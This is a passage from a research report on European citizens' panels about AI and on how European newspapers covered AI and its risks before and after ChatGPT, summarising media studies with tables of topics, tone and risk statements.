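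The English members heard from a wider range of people, including Nick Clegg of Meta and a researcher from the Mozilla Foundation, which helped fund the panel. But their organisers also had a view of the subject. In *Let's give people power over AI*, Tennison and Davies of Connected by Data argue that talk of "frontier" technology makes the public feel unqualified to judge it. They explain that they began with AI already in daily use, such as smart speakers and social media. Starting there makes discussion easier for newcomers, but also directs it towards present harms.

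### Who is responsible when AI does harm

Members in all three countries mostly reasoned about AI as a powerful tool that belongs to somebody. The Belgians wrote that the people who develop and use AI systems are responsible for deepfakes, not the systems themselves. They also wanted humans to be held responsible for what machines do in war.

When they discussed medicine, the Belgian members accepted that doctors and AI both make mistakes, but wanted a doctor to make the final decision because people "can be held accountable". Wanting someone to hold responsible may help explain why most people in IE University's survey chose a fallible human boss over a flawless AI one. The Belgians also feared losing human contact, which better software wouldn't restore.

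Some members of the group trusted human judgement less and thought AI could make diagnoses more objective, for example where a doctor works only with certain pharmaceutical companies. The panel's text also suggests that an AI system, being free of emotion, might sometimes decide against entering a war. These members seem to welcome AI because it might behave better than the people it replaces, a reason Flanders and Nungsari call "substitution".

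Participants also cared about who owns AI. In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (2023), Davies quotes an English member who said that "what could be good in the public sector, could be dangerous in the private". The Belgians worried that a few companies, most of them outside Europe, decide how AI develops. The Swiss proposed a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

Members wanted governments to take most of the responsibility, but to share it with experts, employers and citizens. The seven English recommendations included a global governing body in which citizens sit with experts and governments, and a fund for retraining workers to which employers could contribute. The 20 Swiss proposals included a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a label for work made by humans. The Belgian members wanted people to view images critically, but said they would need help to do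 so.

Members often compared AI with technologies that are already regulated. The English panel suggested that AI models should have something like an aircraft's flight recorder, whose contents would become available when things go wrong. They also welcomed comparisons with nuclear and airline safety at the summit (Davies 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). The Belgians cited the agreements on nuclear weapons, climate and landmines, and liked that some countries had signed the landmine treaty first and let others join later.

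The English members also compared AI with people. Davies's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* (2023) records them asking whether AI has common sense, or the "sixth sense" that lets an interviewer read a job applicant's body language. The Swiss members warned against humanising AI and urged everyone to keep human friends.

### Whether distant dangers came up

The closest to an unprompted mention of catastrophic risk came from England. At an online meeting before the events began, the organisers asked panel members what was already on their minds. Davies lists healthcare, social media, manipulated information, reliance on AI, jobs, and whether AI is safe or could "get into the wrong hands". That phrase could refer to terrorists or scammers, and members already knew that they would be following a summit on AI safety.

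By the end of the week the members were more specific, saying they had wanted to hear more about practical safety systems for AI "as a possible weapon of mass destruction" and about current harms, particularly through social media. They saw no need to choose between these concerns, which people who argue about AI often treat as rivals. None of their seven recommendations mentions weapons, though a global governing body could presumably deal with them.

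One Belgian member wrote a poem comparing AI with TNT and the splitting of the atom, and the panel put it at the start of its text. None of the text's nine main messages mentions machines escaping human control. Members had received some encouragement to think about that. Petit and Oleart report that the organisers gave them a list of books, films and series that included *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer kills astronauts.

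The 40 Swiss members were prompted even more directly, since all had completed the questionnaire in which 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Yet none of their 20 proposals addresses that possibility directly. The closest passage is in the preamble, where members call AI a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on its power to make decisions by itself. They seem to have been thinking more of people letting AI decide for them and coming to depend on it than of a machine seizing power.

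Perhaps many people will express concern about uncontrollable AI in a survey but wouldn't spend much of a four-day meeting on it. The panels' tasks may also have left little room for the subject. The Belgian organisers asked what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes the English members writing postcards from a 2028 in which AI was going well. One hope was that good education about AI would make the future less frightening. A group that has to produce proposals may also prefer problems it knows how to solve, and a cybercrime task force is easier to propose than a defence against superintelligence.

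Experts can also discourage people from discussing the subject. The Royal Academy of Engineering (2024) describes a British public workshop where the invited expert dismissed stories of AI taking over as sensationalised science fiction. If the participants then said little about extinction, that would be weak evidence that they had never worried about it.

All three panels also met before Anthropic staff issued their warnings in September 2026, so a panel meeting today might well spend more time on catastrophe.

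### How members' views changed

The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and the end. Scores run from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement).

| Statement | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |

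Three people dropped out, but their departure can't account for the change. Even if all three had given the most worried answer at the start, losing them would have lowered the average for worry by less than 0.1. The organisers conclude that citizens' panels transform attitudes. That may be true, but they had no comparison group, and they changed the speakers on the last weekend because members seemed too negative. The questionnaire therefore can't separate the effect of learning about AI from the effect of hearing more from people who like it.

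The average of 1.5 on employment means that most members firmly rejected the idea that AI threatens jobs, yet the text they approved that weekend warns of rising unemployment, lower pay and a threat to many professions. Perhaps they found it reassuring that experts expected only 7% of jobs to disappear, a figure the text attributes to the International Monetary Fund. Or they may have thought that the dangers were real but that governments could prevent them.

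In Switzerland, the 39 members who completed a final questionnaire reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before, and the shift was statistically significant. The English organisers relied on conversation instead of a questionnaire. Tennison and Davies write that fear was the main emotion at the start and that members grew more hopeful as they learned what AI could not do. Members were surprised, for instance, that ChatGPT had no information about events after January 2022.

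This gives some support to Neil Chilson's prediction that people will fear AI less as they gain experience with it. But people who are reassured by a product's limits can lose that reassurance when the product improves. Chatbots can now look up today's news, so a new panel could not take comfort in their inability to do so.

Liking AI more did not make panel members want fewer rules. The Belgians came to trust AI more but still asked for stricter treatment of deepfakes, and the Swiss still wanted new laws and audits.

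### Reasons and percentages

The Belgian organisers warn against generalising from their scores. Even a random sample of 60 people would have a margin of error of almost 13 percentage points, and a sample of 11 would have a margin of about 30.

Panels are meant to find people's reasons rather than measure how common they are, so small numbers are less of a problem. One group is enough to show that people can want a human in charge because a human can answer for mistakes, whatever share of the public agrees. Relying on volunteers is still a limitation, because they may leave out reasons that matter to people who stay at home. The choice of experts is a bigger concern, because an argument that a member repeats from that morning's speaker may not be one that many people would think of for themselves. The members' objection to the AI Act's treatment of deepfakes is more likely to be their own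 view, because it went against the policy that the organisers had presented.

Open-ended survey questions can collect reasons from many more people. In Germany, *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) used a sample with quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents read about a fictional dispute between a landlord and a tenant, then described in their own words the risks and benefits of using generative AI for legal advice and for mediation. They also rated on a five-point scale whether the risks outweighed the benefits, and explained their rating.

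The explanations can show, for example, that a respondent chose the middle of the scale because they want cheap advice but fear that the AI will invent a law. Coders can also count how often each reason occurs. But respondents don't have to defend their answers, so the method can't show which reasons would hold up in a discussion. The same follow-up question would be useful in polls about catastrophe. If Public First had asked people why they saw a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity, it could have found out what they imagined happening.

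## How the European press covered AI before ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, European newspapers covered AI mainly in terms of business, research funding and new products. In Britain, more sources came from companies than from academia, and most articles began with something a company had made or announced. Criticism, mostly of biased software and surveillance, grew in the second half of the 2010s. Catastrophic risk got very little space in the German press, according to one study that came close to measuring it. Most of the other studies used categories that would have missed it.

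Nearly all the evidence comes from the UK, Germany, the Netherlands and France. None of these studies includes a Spanish newspaper, so they can't help explain why Spaniards are more favourable to AI than the French.

### Companies in British news

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, Oxford, December 2018), Brennen and Nielsen used counting and close reading to examine 760 articles about AI that six mainstream British outlets published over eight months. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement, and 33% of the sources came from industry, according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. About 17% of the sources were academics, according to its *Academic Sourcing in News Coverage of AI* (2019).

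That leaves about half of the sources for politicians, campaigners and everyone else, so most sources didn't come from companies. Companies' influence is clearer in the 60% of articles about industry, since an article about a new voice assistant is still about a company's product even if it quotes three professors.

Brennen and Nielsen's close reading suggests that friendly coverage of companies was common. The outlets often repeated companies' claims about the value of AI and presented it as an answer to public problems, with little mention of the debates about its effects. They treated AI as a private commercial matter, which left little for governments to do. Articles about companies' products weren't always friendly, though. In 2018, newspapers reported that Amazon's recruitment software had discriminated against women.

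*What to expect when you're expecting robots*, a second study by the same team, found that British news built up expectations of AI through its choice of sources and its use of comparisons. The team concluded that this coverage led readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that together could solve almost any problem. One program reads scans and another steers a car, but a reader who sees both called "AI" may imagine a single thing that can do everything. The journalists meant this as good news. A reader could also conclude that something so capable might do a great deal of harm, though the study did not examine readers.

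### Four years of German coverage

The largest German study, *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, 2022), covers 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021 with AI in the headline or opening paragraph. It is part of MeMo:KI, a project that also runs opinion surveys. The articles came from national and regional newspapers, news websites and computer magazines. The newspapers accounted for about 56% of Germany's print readership, making the sample much broader than most.

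The researchers used topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. People then read the word lists and some sample articles, and give each group a name. This produced 25 usable topics, which the researchers sorted into six perspectives. Adding up the published shares of the topics gives these totals:

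| Perspective | Some of its topics | Share of the coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Trade fairs and talks, company news, investment, smart products | 32% |
| Science | Universities, research centres, medicine | 18% |
| Politics | Germany's AI strategy, regulation, competition with China and the US, military uses | 15% |
| Arts and culture | Films and novels, exhibitions, games | 11% |
| Ethics and society | Social media, discrimination, the distant future | 10% |
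| Technology | Robotics, explanations of how AI works | 10% |

Kieslich and colleagues write that the economic perspective dominates, though this largest of the six perspectives makes up only a third of the coverage. They also summarise an earlier study by Fischer and Puschmann of more than 16,000 articles and posts from leading German media and specialist blogs between 2005 and 2020. That study put the share for business at 42.5%.

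Both figures depend on how researchers categorise topics. The MeMo:KI analysis counts "Photography & Image Recognition" as economy because most of it concerns commercial products, but "deepfakes" is one of the topic's most distinctive words. "Surveys & Studies", another economic topic, includes articles about the labour market. The economic third therefore probably includes some coverage of fake images and lost jobs, two of the harms that worry Europeans most. The 10% for ethics and society understates how much Germans could read about societal harm.

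Coverage also varied by outlet. About an eighth of regional coverage was about events such as trade fairs and lectures, and 16% of specialist media coverage was about new products. The print edition of *Bild*, one of the country's two most-read newspapers, ran only 20 articles in four years that met the researchers' criteria.

### Why companies and governments set the subject

Reporters on a short deadline usually find a product launch easier to cover than academic research, because the company supplies a date, a press release, pictures and somebody to interview. A sociologist who has spent three years studying how job centres use software may have more to tell the public, but on most days nothing has happened to make that research news.

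Kieslich and colleagues cite research showing that technology and science journalists rely heavily on press releases. Many also see their job as a service that teaches readers about new products. Access may have been a problem too. Rana, Roemer and colleagues (2024) mention in *Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* that organisers of AI conferences had kept journalists out of workshops and tutorials.

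There were also few specialists. Nguyen and Hekman counted 1,098 writers behind the 3,098 articles in their British and American sample, but a handful wrote a large share of them. Cade Metz alone wrote close to 200, for *Wired* and *The New York Times*. The work was more evenly spread at *The Guardian*, the only European outlet in the study, where few people wrote more than 20 articles on AI in over eleven years. Occasional writers probably rely more on press releases than specialists do, but specialists may grow close to the companies they cover. Nguyen and Hekman did not test whether specialists were more critical.

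Government announcements also created news. France published a national AI strategy in March 2018, and Germany followed in November. French newspapers published more about AI that year than in any earlier one. In Germany, the MeMo:KI sample contains 194 articles for the first quarter of 2018 and more than 400 for the first quarter of 2019, just after the strategy came out. Coverage fell when the Covid-19 pandemic began, although companies went on developing AI. The fall was steepest in the regional press, where AI coverage dropped to between a fifth and a third of its peak. Coverage recovered in spring 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

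A government strategy could also supply the argument of an article as well as the occasion for it. Köstler and Ossewaarde (2021), in *The making of AI society*, compared 270 pages of German government documents with 47 articles from *Die Welt*, *taz*, *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) and *Die Zeit*, published between March 2018 and November 2019. They coded both by hand for Entman's four functions of a frame. The government's version went roughly like this:

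- **Problem:** Germany is behind in a global race for AI, and its prosperity is at risk.
- **Cause:** China, the United States and others moved first.
- **Judgement:** An AI future is desirable, particularly if the AI is "made in Germany".
- **Remedy:** Invest, cooperate and carry out the government's strategy at once.

All four newspapers repeated the economic part of this. They described a race or a digital arms race, and warned that too little investment would leave Germany behind. *Die Welt* wanted the debate to focus more on AI's opportunities. In this frame, the main danger is having too little AI, so an article can express strong alarm without mentioning any harm AI might do.

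Köstler and Ossewaarde found these ideas in both places, but their selection of articles made this likely. They began with articles about the strategy itself, then searched for AI together with "competition", "participation" or "innovation". This search could easily have missed an article about a wrongful arrest. One author did most of the coding and the other revised it, which is a weaker check than having two people code the same articles separately.

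None of these researchers watched journalists at work, so attributing the coverage to press releases and a shortage of specialists is partly inference. The timing supports this explanation well for governments, because coverage rose when they published something. For companies, a simpler possibility is that AI before 2022 really was largely a commercial technology and newspapers described it accurately. Both explanations may be true. The stronger criticism of the British outlets is that they often repeated companies' claims without mentioning that others disputed them.

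### How positive the coverage was

Studies disagree widely about tone, even within Germany. Rana and colleagues analysed 2,240 articles published up to 2022 in *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Bild* and the regional *Rheinische Post*, excluding duplicates and articles that used their search terms only once. A program compared the words of each article with a dictionary of positive and negative words. It classed about 86% of the articles as positive and about 12% as negative, with little difference between *Bild*, a tabloid, and the other two papers.

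They also cite two other German counts, and the three results are hard to reconcile. A blog post based on about 3,000 publications classed 35% of AI articles in 2021 as positive and 17% as negative, which leaves almost half neutral. An association of digital businesses found positive and negative articles about equally common between 2019 and 2022.

The 86% figure is the least convincing of the three. Only about 2% of the articles in that study were neutral, because an article needed only slightly more positive words than negative ones to count as positive. Journalists writing about a new technology use words like "progress", "help" and "solution" even when they report doubts about its benefits. If the dictionary treats "intelligence" as a positive word, the term "artificial intelligence" also raises the score of every article that uses it. The researchers read some articles themselves and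 mostly agreed with the program's ratings, but each member of the team checked only ten.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Press* (Vergeer, 2020) examined all Dutch newspapers from 2000 to 2018 and found that coverage increased from 2014. Positive and negative sentiment stayed balanced throughout. Football-playing robots were a constant topic, while technology giants and fake news became more prominent in the later years. Religious newspapers published less about AI than others, which surprised Vergeer because subjects such as machine consciousness have religious overtones.

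Duberry and Hamidi (2021), in *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic*, hand-coded 35 articles that mentioned both AI and Covid-19, published over 30 days in four European outlets (*Le Monde*, *The Guardian*, the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* and Politico Europe) and *The New York Times*. The American coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic, and the European coverage was more balanced. With an average of only seven articles per outlet, a single optimistic reporter at *The New York Times* could have produced the difference. Duberry and Hamidi suggest that the timing mattered, because the pandemic was then at its peak in Europe, while the United States was not yet badly affected.

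Together, these studies make it unlikely that European newspapers were mostly hostile to AI before ChatGPT. Whether their coverage appears enthusiastic or neutral depends on the method, so comparing tone between countries would require using the same method in each.

### The growth of criticism

Nguyen and Hekman's study is the best-known evidence that coverage became more critical, but about 60% of its 3,098 articles came from three American outlets, *The New York Times*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. The other 1,249 came from *The Guardian*. The number of articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Some of that increase reflects growth in AI coverage overall, but the overall tone also became more negative over the years.

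More than half of the articles mentioned at least one of the four risks in the study's dictionary. Biased data came up in 931 articles, surveillance in 756, cybercrime or cyberwar in 621 and disinformation in 279. Risks appeared mainly in articles about AI already in use or debates over rules for it. Bias came up in 69% of the articles about governance but only 11% of those about developing the technology.

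*The Guardian* is not representative of the European press, or even of the British press. Nguyen and Hekman note that it leans left and that centre-right newspapers may frame AI differently. Brennen and Nielsen found that left-leaning British outlets emphasised ethics and discrimination, while right-leaning ones emphasised economics and geopolitics. *Guardian* readers therefore probably saw more criticism of AI than the average British newspaper reader.

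French newspapers divided in a similar way after 2020. *L'Humanité*, *Libération*, *Le Monde* and *La Croix* wrote more about facial recognition, civil liberties and regulation, while *Les Échos*, *Le Figaro* and *La Tribune* wrote more about innovation and the economy. Much of the criticism concerned particular projects. When Nice tested facial recognition at its carnival in 2019, local opponents worried less about the trial than about what would follow it, such as a link to police databases. Such a dispute is easier to report than a general argument about ethics because it has a place, a date and two sides willing to be quoted. It therefore helps critics get press coverage, somewhat as a product launch helps companies.

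Köstler and Ossewaarde expected a similar political divide in Germany and found none. The newspapers that repeated the government's economic argument also attacked its strategy as vague and called its promise of "ethical AI" a cover for existing interests. Some of the sharpest criticism came from the conservative FAZ, which accused the government of using ethics to avoid larger questions about power and wealth. But their sample of 47 articles is too small to rule out a divide, and articles chosen because they discuss one government plan are likely to resemble each other.

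The research project Shaping AI compared Germany, France, the UK and Canada from 2012 onwards. *Shaping 21st Century AI*, a summary published by the German Research Foundation (DFG), one of the project's funders, reports that economic arguments dominated the early years in both media and policy. It then describes a second debate, about AI and society, including uses such as facial recognition and predictive software in public services. That debate took shape mainly among policymakers and civil society groups, while the media often presented AI as a business opportunity rather than something in dispute. The summary describes the four countries together, so it doesn't show whether French newspapers were more critical than German ones.

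This account is more cautious than Nguyen and Hekman's, and the German data support it. In the MeMo:KI analysis, the share of coverage about ethics and society stayed low from 2018 to 2021 and did not change significantly. Criticism may have grown within other topics, such as regulation. It may also have grown before 2018, since Nguyen and Hekman's series begins in 2010, when newspapers published little about AI. In the Netherlands, IO+'s *Journalists are writing in a more nuanced way about AI* describes a study of metaphors in five newspapers over 50 years. The study found that coverage had become more nuanced but that journalists tended to write in generalities.

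### How much space catastrophe received

The MeMo:KI topic "Future AI" comes closest to measuring coverage of catastrophic risk before ChatGPT. It covers the distant future, including utopias, dystopias and superintelligence, and its distinctive words include "humanity", "consciousness" and "Hawking", after the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned about AI. The topic made up 2.7% of the German coverage. Only 27 of the 4,968 articles were mainly about it, compared with 85 that were mainly about AI in films, novels and television.

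As an estimate of how much coverage dealt with catastrophe, 2.7% could be too high, because the topic also includes hopeful visions and philosophical articles about whether a machine can think. It could also be too low, because a topic model gives little weight to a brief mention. If an article on EU regulation ends with a professor's warning that AI could one day escape human control, the model will assign nearly all of the article to regulation, even though the warning may be what the reader remembers. Military uses of AI are a separate topic, which makes up a further 2.4% of the coverage.

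Other studies were less able to detect the subject:

| Study | Nearest category | Size of that category | What would happen to an article about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kieslich and colleagues | "Future AI" | 2.7% of the coverage | The model would probably place it here, among utopias and philosophy |
| Nguyen and Hekman | "A.I. Weapons" and "Robots in Culture" | 110 and 691 of 3,098 articles | It would go into a broader group, and the risk dictionary would miss it |
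| Köstler and Ossewaarde | None of the six frames they report | 0 | Coders could have added a frame, but the search would rarely have found the article |
| Rana and colleagues | Negative tone | About 12% of 2,240 articles | It would look the same as an article about fraud or a car crash |

"Robots in Culture" was the largest of Nguyen and Hekman's 14 groups, and its typical words include "fiction", "story" and "novel". The group could well include essays on whether machines might turn against people, alongside reviews of films on the same theme. Counting such essays would mean reading the 691 articles or searching them for words such as "extinction" and "superintelligence".

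Warnings of large-scale danger reached the news when famous people made them. In 2015, French newspapers widely covered an open letter about autonomous weapons whose signatories included Hawking and Elon Musk. In 2017, FAZ reported that Musk and others were warning of killer robots. These warnings concerned weapons that armies might choose to build, not AI systems acting against everybody's wishes, though newspaper readers may not have distinguished the two.

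Many AI researchers believed at the time that the press was frightening people with images from the *Terminator* films. The text studies give this little support, but they can't rule it out, because the software analysed only text. It would classify an article about a university research grant as science even if the article was illustrated with a picture of a Terminator's metal skull.

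## How the European press has covered AI risk since ChatGPT

European newspapers wrote far more about AI after ChatGPT's release, and more of their headlines were negative. Disinformation, criminal misuse and job losses have been among the most common risks in the coverage. In Spain, where researchers counted them month by month, warnings about the survival of humanity became a regular subject but were concentrated in a few months with major AI news. Differences between national presses are much less clear, because most comparisons use only one or two newspapers per country.

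### Fourteen risks in four newspapers

González-Arias and López-García (2024), in *Rethinking the Relation between Media and Their Audience*, examined every text mentioning AI that four newspapers published in January 2024. There were 91 in France's *Le Figaro*, 86 in Spain's *El País*, 82 in French-speaking Belgium's *Le Soir*, and 31 in Portugal's *Público*. The researchers marked each statement about a possible harm to people and noted who made it. They sorted 271 statements into 14 categories of risk. The table shows the percentage of each newspaper's risk statements that fell into each category.

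| Risk | *El País* | *Público* | *Le Soir* | *Le Figaro* | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of public opinion | 25 | 16 | 10 | 42 | 25 |
| General disarray and uncertainty | 22 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 13 |
| Misappropriation of content | 11 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Job disruption | 16 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Loss of privacy and security | 4 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Increased inequality | 8 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
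| Manipulation of desires and feelings | 1 | 0 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Predominance of economic interests | 1 | 8 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| Errors ("hallucinations") | 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| More deaths in armed conflicts | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Bias and discrimination | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Worsening of the environmental crisis | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss of cognitive abilities | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Loss of transparency | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

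The news that month explains much of this. The World Economic Forum had just named disinformation one of the most serious global risks, at the start of a year in which billions of people could vote. *The New York Times* had recently sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training AI on its articles, which put "misappropriation of content" in the news. Newspapers also have a stake in both subjects, because fake news competes with their work and AI companies use that work without paying.

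Bias was the most common risk in the pre-ChatGPT British and American articles that Nguyen and Hekman studied, but it made up 2% of the statements here. The newspapers and counting methods differ, so the lower figure doesn't show that journalists lost interest in bias.

The newspapers also relied on different speakers, again as percentages of their risk statements:

| Who describes the risk | *El País* | *Público* | *Le Soir* | *Le Figaro* | All four |
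|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the text | 32 | 45 | 27 | 40 | 35 |
| Researcher or expert | 22 | 32 | 38 | 19 | 26 |
| Public institution or international organisation | 18 | 5 | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Politician | 12 | 9 | 0 | 17 | 10 |
| Technology company | 9 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Foreign press or news agency | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Readers, anonymous sources, religious authorities | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

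*Le Soir* quoted experts most and no politicians, while *Le Figaro* quoted politicians almost as often as experts. Technology companies made few of the statements in any of the four. The study left out coverage that wasn't about risk, such as reports of new products, so companies may have had more influence on AI coverage as a whole than these results suggest.

### British coverage of misuse, jobs and ChatGPT

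In a much larger study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published from January 2022 to October 2024 in the UK, the United States, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise each negative effect of AI reported in the articles and sort the 36,793 summaries into seven categories. The model's sorting closely matched human sorting of a random sample of 300 summaries.

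Among the British articles, 38.0% covered malicious use of AI, such as cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns, and 36.8% covered socioeconomic or environmental harm, including inequality and effects on the economy. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 21.2%, and misinformation in 18.4%. Problems such as relying too much on AI came up in 10.8%, the highest share in the six countries. American outlets covered malicious use less often (31.1%) and socioeconomic or environmental harm about as often (37.3%).

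The researchers could download only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls. Subscription newspapers such as *The Times* and the *Financial Times* are therefore probably underrepresented, and the British figures mainly cover articles that are free to read.

Allaham and colleagues also compared left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, but only American ones. The outlets furthest to the right wrote more about malicious use and less about socioeconomic harm than those furthest to the left. When the outlets furthest to the right covered the safety of AI systems, they focused on mass harm or extinction, while left-leaning outlets focused on the failings of today's chatbots.

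These results may not apply to Britain, where Roe and Perkins found no strong political divide in headlines about AI and ChatGPT. According to *The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025), a review of 55 studies, they also found that British coverage in ChatGPT's first months leaned towards sensationalism and gave more attention to possible dangers than to benefits. Journalists explained the technology more and quoted more experts, presumably because readers wanted to know what the chatbot was.

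### How the AI anxiety index works

Counts of risks or of positive and negative words can miss the way a text portrays AI. "AI plans to cure cancer" is positive, but it presents the technology as a being with its own intentions. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, tried to measure this kind of portrayal, which they call AI anxiety. They chose a leading national and a leading regional newspaper from each of five countries (the UK, Spain, France, Germany and the United States) and built an index in five steps:

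1. They collected 1,682 headlines about AI from 1 June 2022 to 31 May 2023, the six months before and after ChatGPT's release, and translated them into English by machine.
2. They measured 14 features and kept nine. These are whether AI performs the action in the headline, whether the verb describes something humans do, whether the headline raises a fear such as AI replacing people or escaping control, how few people, places and organisations it names, whether it asks a question, how easy it is to read, and how many pronouns, clickbait signal words and references to the future or uncertainty it contains.
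3. They standardised each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a count of pronouns and a readability score are on the same scale.
4. They used principal component analysis to reduce the nine features to three components.
5. They added each headline's three component scores and converted the total to a scale from 0 to 10.

Principal component analysis is useful when features overlap. For example, a headline in which AI "decides" something has both AI as the actor and a human verb, so counting the two separately would partly count the same thing twice. The method looks for the weighted sum of the features that varies most between headlines:

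component score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₉*z*₉

Here each *z* is a standardised feature and each *w* is a weight. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first, and the third is built the same way. The weights therefore depend only on which features occur together, not on the researchers' opinion of which matter most. No readers took part, so the index can't show that a headline makes anyone anxious.

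Two headlines from the published data show what raises a headline's score on the index. In June 2022 *El País* reported that AI "will recognise art thanks to citizen science". Its component scores were 3.40, −0.78 and −0.34, which add up to 2.28, or 5.8 on the final scale. The score is high because AI is the actor, the verb describes a human action and the sentence is about the future. In May 2023 *The Guardian* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, had left Google and was warning about the dangers of misinformation. That headline scored only 2.3 because the actor is a person and the headline names both him and a company.

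The index therefore measures how independent of people AI appears in a headline more than how frightening the news is. The nine features are also only weakly related to one another. Their reliability coefficient, McDonald's omega, was 0.587, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

A peer reviewer asked why it was enough to study headlines alone. Sanguinetti and Palomo replied that headlines have to attract clicks and are more likely to describe AI in human terms, which makes them a good place to look for distortion. This is reasonable for a study of distortion, but the results don't show how the articles themselves described AI.

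### Which newspapers scored highest

The ten newspapers published 273 headlines about AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release and 1,409 in the six months after. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones in both periods, but the positive share fell by about a quarter and the negative share rose by more than half. The index rose by about 11% overall.

| Newspaper | Country and type | Place (1 = most anxious) | Change after ChatGPT |
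|---|---|---|---|
| *Manchester Evening News* | UK, regional | 1 | +16% |
| *The Guardian* | UK, national | 2 | −6% |
| *The New York Times* | US, national | 3 | Fell |
| *Ouest France* | France, regional | 4 | Rose |
| *Münchner Merkur* | Germany, regional | 5 | +19% |
| *El País* | Spain, national | 6 or 7 | +13% |
| *San Francisco Chronicle* | US, regional | 6 or 7 | +50% |
| *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* | Germany, national | 8 or 9 | −20% |
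| *Le Monde* | France, national | 8 or 9 | −9% |
| *La Voz de Galicia* | Spain, regional | 10 | +59% |

The index fell by 7% for the national newspapers as a group and rose by 61% for the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newspapers which had rarely covered AI before lacked the expertise to cover it soberly. *La Voz de Galicia* had covered it often, usually through local stories about a university project or a hospital, and had the lowest score of all.

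The 61% increase is probably an exaggeration. It is larger than the increase at any of the four regional newspapers with a published figure, which can happen when the mix of newspapers changes. *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the calmest headlines, supplied roughly three-quarters of the regional headlines before ChatGPT and about a third afterwards. That shift would have raised the regional average even if no newspaper had changed its style.

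Some results also depend on very few headlines. Judging by the growth figures, the *Manchester Evening News* seems to have published one headline about AI before ChatGPT's release and 27 after it, so neither its first place nor its 16% increase is reliable.

### How often extinction appears

None of these studies has a separate category for extinction. González-Arias and López-García include threats to human survival in "general disarray and uncertainty", along with the speed of change, rivalry between the United States and China, and risks that nobody can measure. This category made up 22% of risk statements in *El País* and 2% in *Le Figaro*, and extinction alone must have made up less in most cases. Allaham and colleagues put extinction in the same category as chatbots that don't work properly, and that category appeared in fewer than 20% of the British articles.

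The best evidence on changes over time comes from Spain. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,705 articles that six Spanish news outlets published between December 2022 and November 2023. The researchers searched the articles for the word *riesgo* ("risk") and classified about 550 statements by who or what was at risk. "Civilisation and humanity" was the most common category (27.7%), followed by individuals (26.5%) and the economy (17.9%). The environment accounted for under 1%.

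The first category is wider than extinction, since it also includes autonomous weapons, espionage and disinformation campaigns that could destabilise societies. But it does include loss of control over superintelligent systems, pandemics and nuclear war. Dividing the monthly counts by the number of articles shows how closely the subject followed the news:

| Period | Articles about AI | Risk statements | Statements about civilisation and humanity | The latter per 100 articles |
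|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 234 | 80 | 25 | 10.7 |
| May 2023 | 316 | 69 | 31 | 9.8 |
| November 2023 | 411 | 100 | 42 | 10.2 |
| The other nine months | 1,744 | 299 | 54 | 3.1 |

These statements were about three times as frequent in the three peak months as in the rest of the year, but even at the peaks there was only about one for every ten articles. The search would have missed any warning that didn't use the word *riesgo*, so the true frequency was probably higher. The counts are also approximate, because the paper lists more passages for one outlet after irrelevant ones were removed than before.

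García-Orosa and colleagues link the pause letter to a moderate increase in coverage in March and the extinction statement to the peak in May, but the dates suggest otherwise. The letter reached the European news on 29 March, so most of its effect should appear in the April figures, which were high. The extinction statement came out on 30 May and can't explain much of what newspapers printed that month. Hinton's departure from Google at the start of May and the testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the US Senate on 16 May are more likely explanations for the peak.

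November is also hard to interpret. The Bletchley summit took place at the start of the month, but OpenAI's board later removed Altman, who soon returned, and many articles about the dispute discussed the dangers of AI. Weekly counts would help separate coverage of the two events.

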